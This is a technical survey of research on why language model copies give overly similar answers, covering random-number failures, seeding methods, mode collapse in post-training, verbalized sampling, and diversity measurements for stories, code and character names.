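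Abaskohi and colleagues tested a wider range of 448 tasks, including word problems, short programs that use random numbers, and shuffling a list. Each model answered each task in 100 separate calls at T = 1. It failed a task only if a statistical test found a mismatch with the right distribution so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in 10,000 times. An ordinary random-number generator always met this lenient standard. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. Larger models did not always do better, since the very small Qwen3.5-2B passed 18%.

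The fault rarely showed in small samples. With only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the time. Someone who tried the model once or twice would see plausible random numbers and would notice the repetition only by comparing answers across the fleet.

Reasoning before answering raised Nemotron's score by about one percentage point and DeepSeek V3.2's by between three and four. But varied reasoning is an unreliable sign of varied decisions. Qwen3.5-35B mentioned many candidate numbers in its reasoning but kept repeating one in its final answers. In samples of 20, the numbers taken from its reasoning passed 47% of the tasks, while its final answers passed 17%. Nemotron showed the reverse, with 84% for its final answers and 50% for the numbers in its reasoning.

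Temperature mattered more, up to a point. On the text and programming tasks, Nemotron passed 5% at T = 0.1, 34% at T = 1 and 40% at T = 1.2, with no further gain at 1.5. GPT-4o did worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests. At T = 1.2, its separate answers to the 70/30 task were still off by 21 percentage points, and when asked for lists, it produced unreadable text for three of the 15 distributions in five attempts. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10, but the answers still failed the tests and often lacked a number where the instructions required one.

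None of these studies covers models released since autumn 2026, which may do better. In earlier models, neither greater size nor more reasoning reliably solved the problem.

### Supplying the randomness

Models are much better at converting a random number into a choice than at producing a random number. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked for one of seven colors. Given 0.639, a model can multiply by 7, get 4.47, and take the fifth color on the list. Given a random number in this way, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights passed the test for an even choice among ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion could also produce numbers that followed a bell curve.

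The copies' independence then comes from the operator's random numbers, so each home needs its own number. An operator can get an exact 500/500 split by giving half the homes a number below one half and the rest a number above it, provided the copies convert the numbers correctly. For a choice this simple, ordinary software could make the draw without a language model, as it does in the British chargers. A supplied number is more useful when the model first has to work out the options or their probabilities.

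Another approach is to let the model write and run a random-number program. When Gu and colleagues allowed this, the Gemini models wrote suitable code, but the answers were still badly distributed. The code usually set no seed, and the researchers suspect that the environment running it used the same seed each time, which would make every call start the same sequence of numbers.

Telling the models to take the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which followed the instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line. Even with the clock, calls made at almost the same moment could favor certain numbers. A fleet that receives its prices at the same moment every evening would be especially prone to this. Asking each model to make up its own seed didn't help, because the models favored certain seeds too.

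*String Seed of Thought* (2025), by Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba, describes a method that needs no outside source of randomness. The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from the string. The choice then depends on many smaller draws instead of one lopsided draw. The paper reports nearly ideal results in tasks where the model must choose among options with specified probabilities, particularly for highly capable models and longer reasoning.

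A simple version of the calculation shows why it can work. Suppose each character has a numerical code, and the copy chooses 01:00 if the sum of the codes is even and 03:30 if it is odd. If each of n characters independently has an odd code with probability q, then:

P(even sum) = ½ [1 + (1 − 2q)ⁿ]

The bias in the split shrinks exponentially as the string grows. With a strong bias of q = 0.9, a single character gives a 90/10 split, but 16 characters give about 51/49.

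This depends on the characters varying from copy to copy. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 random strings of 16 characters from each of six models. The prompt allowed 95 characters, but Kimi K2.5 used only 29. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters. If the first eight characters are the same in every copy, only the other eight contribute randomness, and the split in the example above worsens to about 58/42.

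Guo and colleagues' own method, dual-seed comparison, has the model write two strings, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. It writes a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same biases and are independent of each other, either is equally likely to have the higher character, so most of the bias cancels out. Ties count as 0, which makes the probability of a 1:

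P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

For example, if 4% of the positions are ties, the probability of a 1 is 48%. Sixteen comparisons give a 16-digit binary number. The model converts this number into a fraction between 0 and 1, then converts the fraction into its choice.

The researchers tested five models on five distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each combination. Their method came closest to the target in 24 of the 25 cases, measured by the largest gap between the output and target distributions. They also repeated the exam-question test with Qwen3.5-9B, using a shorter version of the method that leaves out the shuffling. The agreement rates here are calculated from the average shares they report.

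| Method | A | B | C | D | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to spread the answers evenly | 3.3% | 20.3% | 63.9% | 12.5% | 47% |
| String Seed of Thought | 14.9% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Dual-seed comparison | 26.2% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.1% | 25% |

The inventors of the winning method made the comparison, and they acknowledge that String Seed of Thought wasn't designed for the continuous distributions in their main test. It still brought the exam questions much of the way to an even spread.

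Dual-seed comparison requires the model to do several steps of arithmetic without a mistake, and each choice takes many extra tokens. The model also writes the second string with the first in its context, so the two may be related. When Guo and colleagues replaced the model's strings with ones from a random-number program, the error fell further. They warn against using the method for security, since someone who knows the prompt and has enough access to the system could predict the strings.

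Both string methods still depend on token sampling. At T = 0, or with one sampling seed shared by all the copies, the copies would write the same strings and make the same choice, unless rounding differences changed their output.

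## How post-training narrows the range of answers

The finished Think version of OLMo 3 7B had a strong preference for 3 when it chose random digits, but the base version did not. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, so its probabilities roughly follow what people write. Developers then put it through post-training, which has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

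At some point during these stages, many models undergo mode collapse, in which their answers concentrate on a few typical ones even though many others are valid. This raises the agreement rate among copies that share a prompt, because they all sample from the same narrowed distribution.

### The reward and the penalty

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers usually fit a reward r to these choices, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends on the gap between the two rewards:

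P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

The next step adjusts the model so that its answers earn high rewards. On its own, this could push the model towards any strange text that happened to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − λ Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

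Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of the same answer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

To find the best π, define a new distribution π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes π_ref cancel out:

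J(π) = λ log Z − λ Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is another KL divergence, so J is highest when it is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The optimal model is therefore:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible at the start keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak, because that probability can still be tiny. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by 1, which means raters would choose it 73% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the optimal model makes that answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Every copy would then almost always choose it over the other, even though about a quarter of raters would not.

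GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this narrowing to the training objective. In common settings, such as a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the distribution that training aims for is already concentrated. Equal rewards don't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones, because the formula for that distribution multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

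### Raters favor familiar text

The same formula implies that equal rewards don't narrow the range of answers. Suppose three charging hours suit a household equally well, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all three earn the same reward, the probabilities don't change, and two copies still agree 38% of the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers tend to get unequal rewards, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. The base model's own probabilities provide a measure of familiarity, so they write the reward as:

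r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first term is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/λ)·exp(r_true(y)/λ)

Among equally good answers the last factor is the same for all, so their probabilities are proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/λ. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1 and sharpens the distribution. For the three charging hours:

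| α | λ | Exponent | Probabilities | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.002 | 0.94 |

With an exponent of 4, about 870 cars in a fleet of 1,000 would go to the first hour instead of 500, although no household benefits. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 for whole answers has the same effect, but here the sharpening is in the model's weights.

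Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness score. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was estimated at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer with a typical advantage in probability was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than an answer with an equally large disadvantage.

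This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence for the size of the exponent. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are equal for one-token answers. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, so with λ = 0.2 the exponent would be about 1.03 instead of 3.9. Familiar text may also be clearer, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity that the correctness scores don't measure.

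### Where the variety goes

The developers of the Olmo 3 models released a version from every stage of training, so researchers can compare the same model before and after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion weights, by drawing 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks at T = 0.6. It measured variety by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between these lists.

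The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, and learned to do so by imitating two other models. The Instruct versions answer directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
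|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full training sequences, most of the loss of variety came from imitation, before preference training began. Typicality bias in raters' choices therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. Two related teacher models write similar answers, and a student that imitates them well will too. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety.

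In story writing, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the study's scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On grade-school mathematics, 16 answers were equivalent to 1.3 different ones. Similarly, the chargers sent differently worded messages but all started at the same time.

However, this measure would count two messages as nearly identical if they recommended 01:00 and 03:30 in otherwise similar language. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also tested whether answers contradicted one another. On contested topics, the Think model's answers did so on balance despite their similar phrasing, but the Instruct model's did not. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

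Some of the variety lost in post-training was only variety in the base model's mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained in a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% in one programming test and less than 10% in another. Post-training also improved the stories. A model acting as judge rated the post-trained models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

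Making the Think models answer without reasoning left their final answers about as similar to one another as before, and it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 32 on geometry. The narrowing is in the weights, so an operator can't remove it by switching the reasoning off.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports the same general decline in a different model family. A similar score for variety of meaning fell from 22.5% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model to 5.3% after preference training turned it into Tulu 3.

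### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *UpSkill* (2026) illustrates the effect on a model that is unsure. Suppose the right answer to a kind of question is "yes" in 70% of cases and the model can't tell which. Training on examples teaches it to answer "yes" 70% of the time, matching the data, but it is then right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time, so the reward pushes the model toward doing that. Two copies that agreed 58% of the time then always agree.

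When several answers are correct, the reward neither encourages nor discourages using more than one. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores exactly as well as one that uses every correct answer.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows that when a model makes only a few attempts per problem, chance can gradually suppress methods that are just as good as the others. If a method has a 2% probability and the model makes eight attempts, the method is absent from about 85% of rounds. Training in those rounds makes the methods that did appear more likely and the absent one less likely. Once a method has become rare enough, ordinary training seldom recovers it.

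Researchers usually test for this narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training has concentrated a model on fewer methods, pass@1 should rise while pass@k falls for large k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points after training while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

That result comes from one model, and a drop of 3.4 points could easily be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared nine public models with their starting versions, including four models that earlier papers had used as main evidence for the effect. Only one narrowly passed a statistical test for a crossover, and none passed after a correction for running several tests. If training simply sharpened the starting model, problems that were equally hard for that model should all have moved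 the same way after training, but they didn't.

So the evidence that this training makes models solve fewer problems in many tries is weaker than it looked. Pass@k also does not measure whether the training makes copies more alike, because a model could lose all but one correct method for every problem without any change in pass@k. The Olmo measurements address this more directly, and they are mixed. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but the last stage of the Instruct model's training lowered variety by 37 percentage points on grade-school mathematics.

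### Models that vary too much

Some of the early evidence on preference training was also mixed. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that it reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in following instructions, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Skobelev and colleagues question whether narrowing is a built-in tendency of language models.

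This narrowing can be measured by dividing the rate at which two runs of a model agree by the rate at which two people agree on the same question. A ratio of 2 means that the runs agree twice as often as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more varied than people's. When four small post-trained models were told to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1.

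In a programming task, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. Programs from the two Gemma models were too uniform, while those from the two Qwen models were too varied. Median ratios across the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. After roughly 3,000 survey examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1. Smaller amounts of data could first move the ratio away from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before it came back down.

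The theory in the paper explains why a model's agreement rate can be higher or lower than the human rate. The agreement rate is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, so random errors in those probabilities tend to raise it. If people split 50/50, they agree 50% of the time, but two answers from a model that has learned either 60/40 or 40/60 agree 52% of the time. The model's rate is too low when it hasn't yet learned a strong human preference. If people split 90/10 and the model 70/30, its agreement rate is 58% instead of 82%. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two agreement rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points.

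The tests used models with no more than about 4 billion weights, and results varied widely between questions, which the medians don't show. Still, the tests are strong evidence against the claim that training must narrow a model's answers. Whether it does depends on the data. But copies that match the spread of human answers may still not vary enough. If 90% of households would choose 01:00, about 90% of perfectly calibrated copies will too, and the transformer will have the same problem as before.

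### Valid answers out of order

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults in the token probabilities that stop operators from getting variety by changing the sampling settings. The paper calls a token valid if at least one acceptable answer continues from it.

The first fault is that the distribution puts nearly all the probability on a few valid tokens and leaves the other valid tokens in a long tail with many invalid ones. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city. Raising the temperature makes the whole tail more likely, so it adds variety but also nonsense, like the stray tokens in the earlier example.

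The second fault is that the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones. If every valid token ranked above every invalid one, an operator could cut off the list after the last valid token and flatten the probabilities of those that remained. In a story-writing test with a Qwen3.5 model, the researchers tried cut-offs as far down as the 80,000th token. The share of valid tokens among those kept fell sharply near the top of the list, yet valid alternatives still appeared far down it. No cut-off could keep most of the valid tokens without also letting in many invalid ones.

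Faults in order and shape can occur separately. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a US state, a cut-off based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect scores for both validity and variety. The order was therefore right, and the usual settings had failed only because of the shape. When the task was to produce random numbers, the same cut-off did not fully restore variety.

Small losses of variety at each token compound over an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if the probabilities fall off geometrically with rank, and the operator tolerates almost no invalid answers, temperature alone can cover at most about half of the valid range for each point where the answer could branch. With ten such points, it can cover less than a thousandth of the range. Real distributions only roughly follow this shape, but variety did shrink with length in their tests with random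 numbers.

In another experiment, a judge model identified the valid tokens, and the software drew only from those for the first two tokens of an answer. The average distance in meaning between answers was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The results varied a lot between prompts, but they suggest that the model still contains valid alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

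This account describes where the variety is stuck more than how it got there. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models, found that larger ones ranked valid tokens only slightly better, and left the contributions of the different training stages to future work. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the broader view that uniform answers and overconfident errors are both failures of calibration. They too offer this as a way to diagnose the problems and don't claim that poor calibration is the only cause. They also note that a model can correctly state probabilities that its own answers fail to follow.

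### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling uses that gap. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of just one joke. Even a model that always gives its most typical response should then produce some variety, because a typical list of five jokes contains different jokes.

The method worked well in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. These are their average scores for variety of meaning, with the number of answers held equal:

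| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but most of the gain came from asking for a list. Also asking for probabilities accounted for about a third of the improvement for poems, two fifths for stories and a tenth for jokes. An independent comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all the answers covered 90% of the possibilities, and one that also asked for probabilities covered 84%. The two requests performed about equally with a small Llama model.

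With Tulu 3, verbalized sampling brought the score after preference training from 5.3% back up to about 15%, two thirds of the base model's level. In simulated conversations where one side asks the other to donate to a charity, verbalized sampling also brought the amounts that models gave closer to what people had given.

Both kinds of list lowered the ratings of the writing, though less for larger models, and asking for long lists lowered them further. Versions that let the model reason first or spread the request over several turns avoided this drop, and even improved the writing of larger models. Lists also require more computation, because a copy that writes five candidates and uses one produces several times as much text for each decision.

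Once each copy in a fleet has listed its options, something still has to choose one. If two copies write the same five options and a program picks one at random for each copy, they will agree 20% of the time, but the randomness comes from the program. Choosing according to the model's stated probabilities would spread the copies less. When asked for US states, GPT-4.1 gave probabilities that were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages, and about as far from an even spread as its ordinary answers had been. Such probabilities are useful for recovering what the model learned from its text, but not much help in keeping 1,000 cars apart.

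*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that draws a large pool of answers, then picks a set whose members are both good and unlike each other. On mathematics problems, the method increased variety while the chance that the set contained a right answer changed by at most one percentage point. Separate copies couldn't do this by themselves, because avoiding similar answers requires comparing all the candidates.

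### Training that keeps the variety

Li, Galhotra and Cardie try to stop the narrowing while it happens. They store a range of correct solutions from the base model and train on them again whenever the current model starts to lose them. This balanced accuracy and variety better than earlier methods on six sets of mathematics problems and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

*F-GRPO* (2026) adjusts how strongly each problem affects training according to its difficulty. In its experiments, training with eight attempts per problem instead of two improved accuracy on the first try but reduced success within 256 tries. The adjusted method raised success within 256 tries without lowering first-try accuracy or requiring more attempts during training. These results suggest that training can preserve variety without reducing quality, although the papers mostly measure variety by whether a model can still solve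 problems and seldom by how often two copies agree.

Skipping the stages that cause the narrowing lowers accuracy. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but solved only 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems on one try, while the Instruct model solved 80% and the Think model 93%. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing the example answers from more than one or two teacher models. They expect this to slow the loss of variety but doubt that it would raise the final level.

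A more radical approach changes the training target. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, replaces the concentrated target with one that has several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one. Training then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the three equally good charging hours also had equal rewards, each would get a probability of one third, and the agreement rate would be 33%, the lowest possible with three options. If raters' preference for the familiar has already raised the familiar hour's reward, that hour will still get more than one third, but the exponential in the ordinary formula will no longer magnify the difference.

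## How similar repeated open-ended answers are

Sampling can make copies differ much more on a request for a slogan or a short story, which has thousands of good answers, than on a charging decision, which has only a few. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested on a large scale how much language models' answers to such open-ended requests vary.

The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and picked 100 for the test. One was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and another was for a short description of some iPhone cases. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every request 50 times in separate runs, at T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

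The researchers compared the answers by their embeddings, the lists of numbers representing meaning that Karouzos and colleagues also used. The usual score for two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

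Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity score over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers each model gave to each request. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. When they raised the temperature to 2 and used a min-p of 0.1 to keep the text readable, fewer answers were almost identical, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8 and 81% scored above 0.7.

Answers from different models were alike too, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions of the cases.

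In the paper's best-known example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers formed two visible groups when the researchers plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. The larger group compared time to a river and the smaller one to a weaver.

### What a score of 0.8 leaves open

Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8. However, those pairs mostly answer different requests, and Jiang and colleagues say they are not a matched baseline. Two descriptions of an iPhone case will share a topic, a format and many words even if their selling points are quite different.

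Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated how much of the similarity score comes from answering the same request. Using answers from 43 models, provided by Jiang and colleagues, they looked for pairs that answered one request with different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when the researchers grouped the answers' embeddings to find them, and 0.70 when they had a language model label each answer's main idea. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

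So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea. But the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, even at the high temperature, so a shared topic and format can't explain all of the similarity. The evidence across models is weaker, because an average of 0.71 between two models is about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

Very different sets of answers can also have the same average similarity. Suppose half the answers express one idea and half express another, and pairs score 0.9 when they share an idea and 0.7 when they don't. The average is then about 0.8. It is also 0.8 if every answer expresses the same idea in looser paraphrases that score 0.8 with one another. Two copies agree on the idea half the time in the first case and always in the second.

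Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a language model read the time metaphors and record what each one compared time to. A second, separate reading of 200 answers matched the first in 198 cases on whether a river was present. In 2,150 answers from the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so the second group on the map was much less important than it looked. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river. Some of these answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 that settled on one, 85.1% used a river, so two of them picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time.

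The critique therefore corrects the description of the answers as two groups but confirms that they were concentrated. Time was a favorable example for showing concentration, though, because when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers from the same model on twelve topics, the answers about time varied the least.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so answers from a group of people might also cluster on that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

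### Stories by people and by models

When researchers compare language models' answers with people's, the models' answers are usually more alike. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The average similarity was 0.535 among the models' answers and 0.347 among people's. Part of the gap may come from length, because the models' answers typically had 31 words and covered four themes, while people's had 12 words and covered one. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found a similar gap on standard creativity tests, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

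Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided choosing a threshold. They took 44 prompts from an online writing forum, each with two stories that different people had posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models wrote two stories for each prompt. In each comparison, a judge decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third.

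When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the first story, it was usually the more similar one. For most of the larger models, this happened 80% to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the first story and the candidates were by another person and a model, the human candidate was more similar only 30.8% of the time, so people's stories were less like one another than like the models' stories.

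Software made most of these judgments by comparing summaries of themes, events and outcomes, and it agreed with human readers 82% of the time. The readers judged only seven comparisons between a story by the same model and one by a person, but they chose the model's story every time.

In comparisons among versions of OLMo 3 7B and human stories, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered the fine-tuned version's rate from 99% to 77%, but hardly changed the rates of the versions that had also gone through preference training. Varying top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any version.

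### Algorithms in programs

Two programs can look different and still use the same algorithm. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) asked 24 models to solve 1,000 programming-contest problems, with 50 attempts at each, and compared the results with correct human solutions. They trained an embedding model to recognize when two programs use different algorithms, and used it to calculate a Vendi score for each set of programs. The score is the effective number of different programs in the set, ranging from 1 if all the programs are the same to n if n programs have nothing in common.

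Human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The best model scored 4.84, about a third as much, although the models had 50 attempts and the median problem had only 25 human solutions. The embedding model agreed only moderately with a panel of six large language models about which programs differed, so the score may partly reflect coding style, which varies a lot between human authors.

A second test used labels instead of embeddings. For each problem, the researchers chose two human solutions with different approaches and checked whether a set of ten programs included both approaches. When the two solutions differed in overall strategy, ten separate attempts by Gemma 4 31B included both approaches 28% of the time, compared with 70% for ten other human solutions.

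Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the Vendi score, and raising it to 1.2 added another 0.5. Weaker models also wrote fewer correct programs at higher temperatures. Combining the output of all 24 models gave a score of only 6.69. The models tended to prefer whichever approach was more popular among people.

Showing Gemma its earlier solutions and asking for a different one produced much more variety than separate attempts did. In sets of 25, its score reached 70.5% of the human level, and ten programs covered both strategies 61% of the time. So Gemma could write many of the less common algorithms, but it seldom did in separate attempts.

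### Counting repeated names

Character names can be compared by exact match, without a similarity score. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each model wrote about 200 stories under each set of instructions. They then calculated the agreement rate for names, which is the chance that two characters from the same model's stories share a name.

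With ordinary instructions, two characters shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, with a range of 1.4% to 18.8% between models. The rate would probably be higher for copies writing in one language, because each language had its own favorite names. In English, 18.0% of characters were called Elara. In French, 16.6% were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of newborns. Two characters from the French stories would therefore both be called Leo about 2.8% of the time, compared with about 0.005% for two newborns. Novelists may reuse names more than parents do, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 500 times.

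Some of the obvious remedies did little:

- **Reasoning first.** It raised the rate by between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points in the four model families that allowed a comparison.
- **Asking the model to avoid clichéd names.** The average rate rose slightly, though the change could be chance.
- **Banning each model's 20 most common names.** The rate fell by about 5 points, but new favorites appeared. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock.

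Verbalized sampling reduced the average rate far more, from 7.3% to 0.8%. The model first wrote the story with gaps for the names, then listed five sets of names with probabilities, and software drew one set. A shared record that blocked names already in frequent use lowered the rate to 0.4%, but this again relies on central coordination.

Even with verbalized sampling, Elara remained the most common name in a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at a steady 9–12% of characters. Generating more stories adds rare names, but the extra stories come from the same distribution, so the common names stay as common as before.

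### Thinking in another language

A reasoning model can think in one language and answer in another. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used this to vary the reasoning text that precedes the answer. They started the model's reasoning with a few words in the chosen language, let it continue, and then made it answer in English. They compared 15 languages at T = 0.6 and used a classifier to count how many of 15 answers differed in substance.

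The table converts their results into the average number of different answers out of 15. NoveltyBench is another set of 100 open-ended requests, and the Infinity-Chat requests come from the collection used in *Artificial Hivemind*. "Other" is the average over the 14 languages besides English, and "mixed" means that each of the 15 runs used a different language.

| Model | NoveltyBench: English | Other | Mixed | Infinity-Chat: English | Other | Mixed |
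|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

When Qwen3-8B switched from English to another language on NoveltyBench, the number of different answers rose by about a quarter, but the embedding similarity between answers fell only from 0.873 to 0.847. Ratings of the answers' quality fell by one or two points out of 100.

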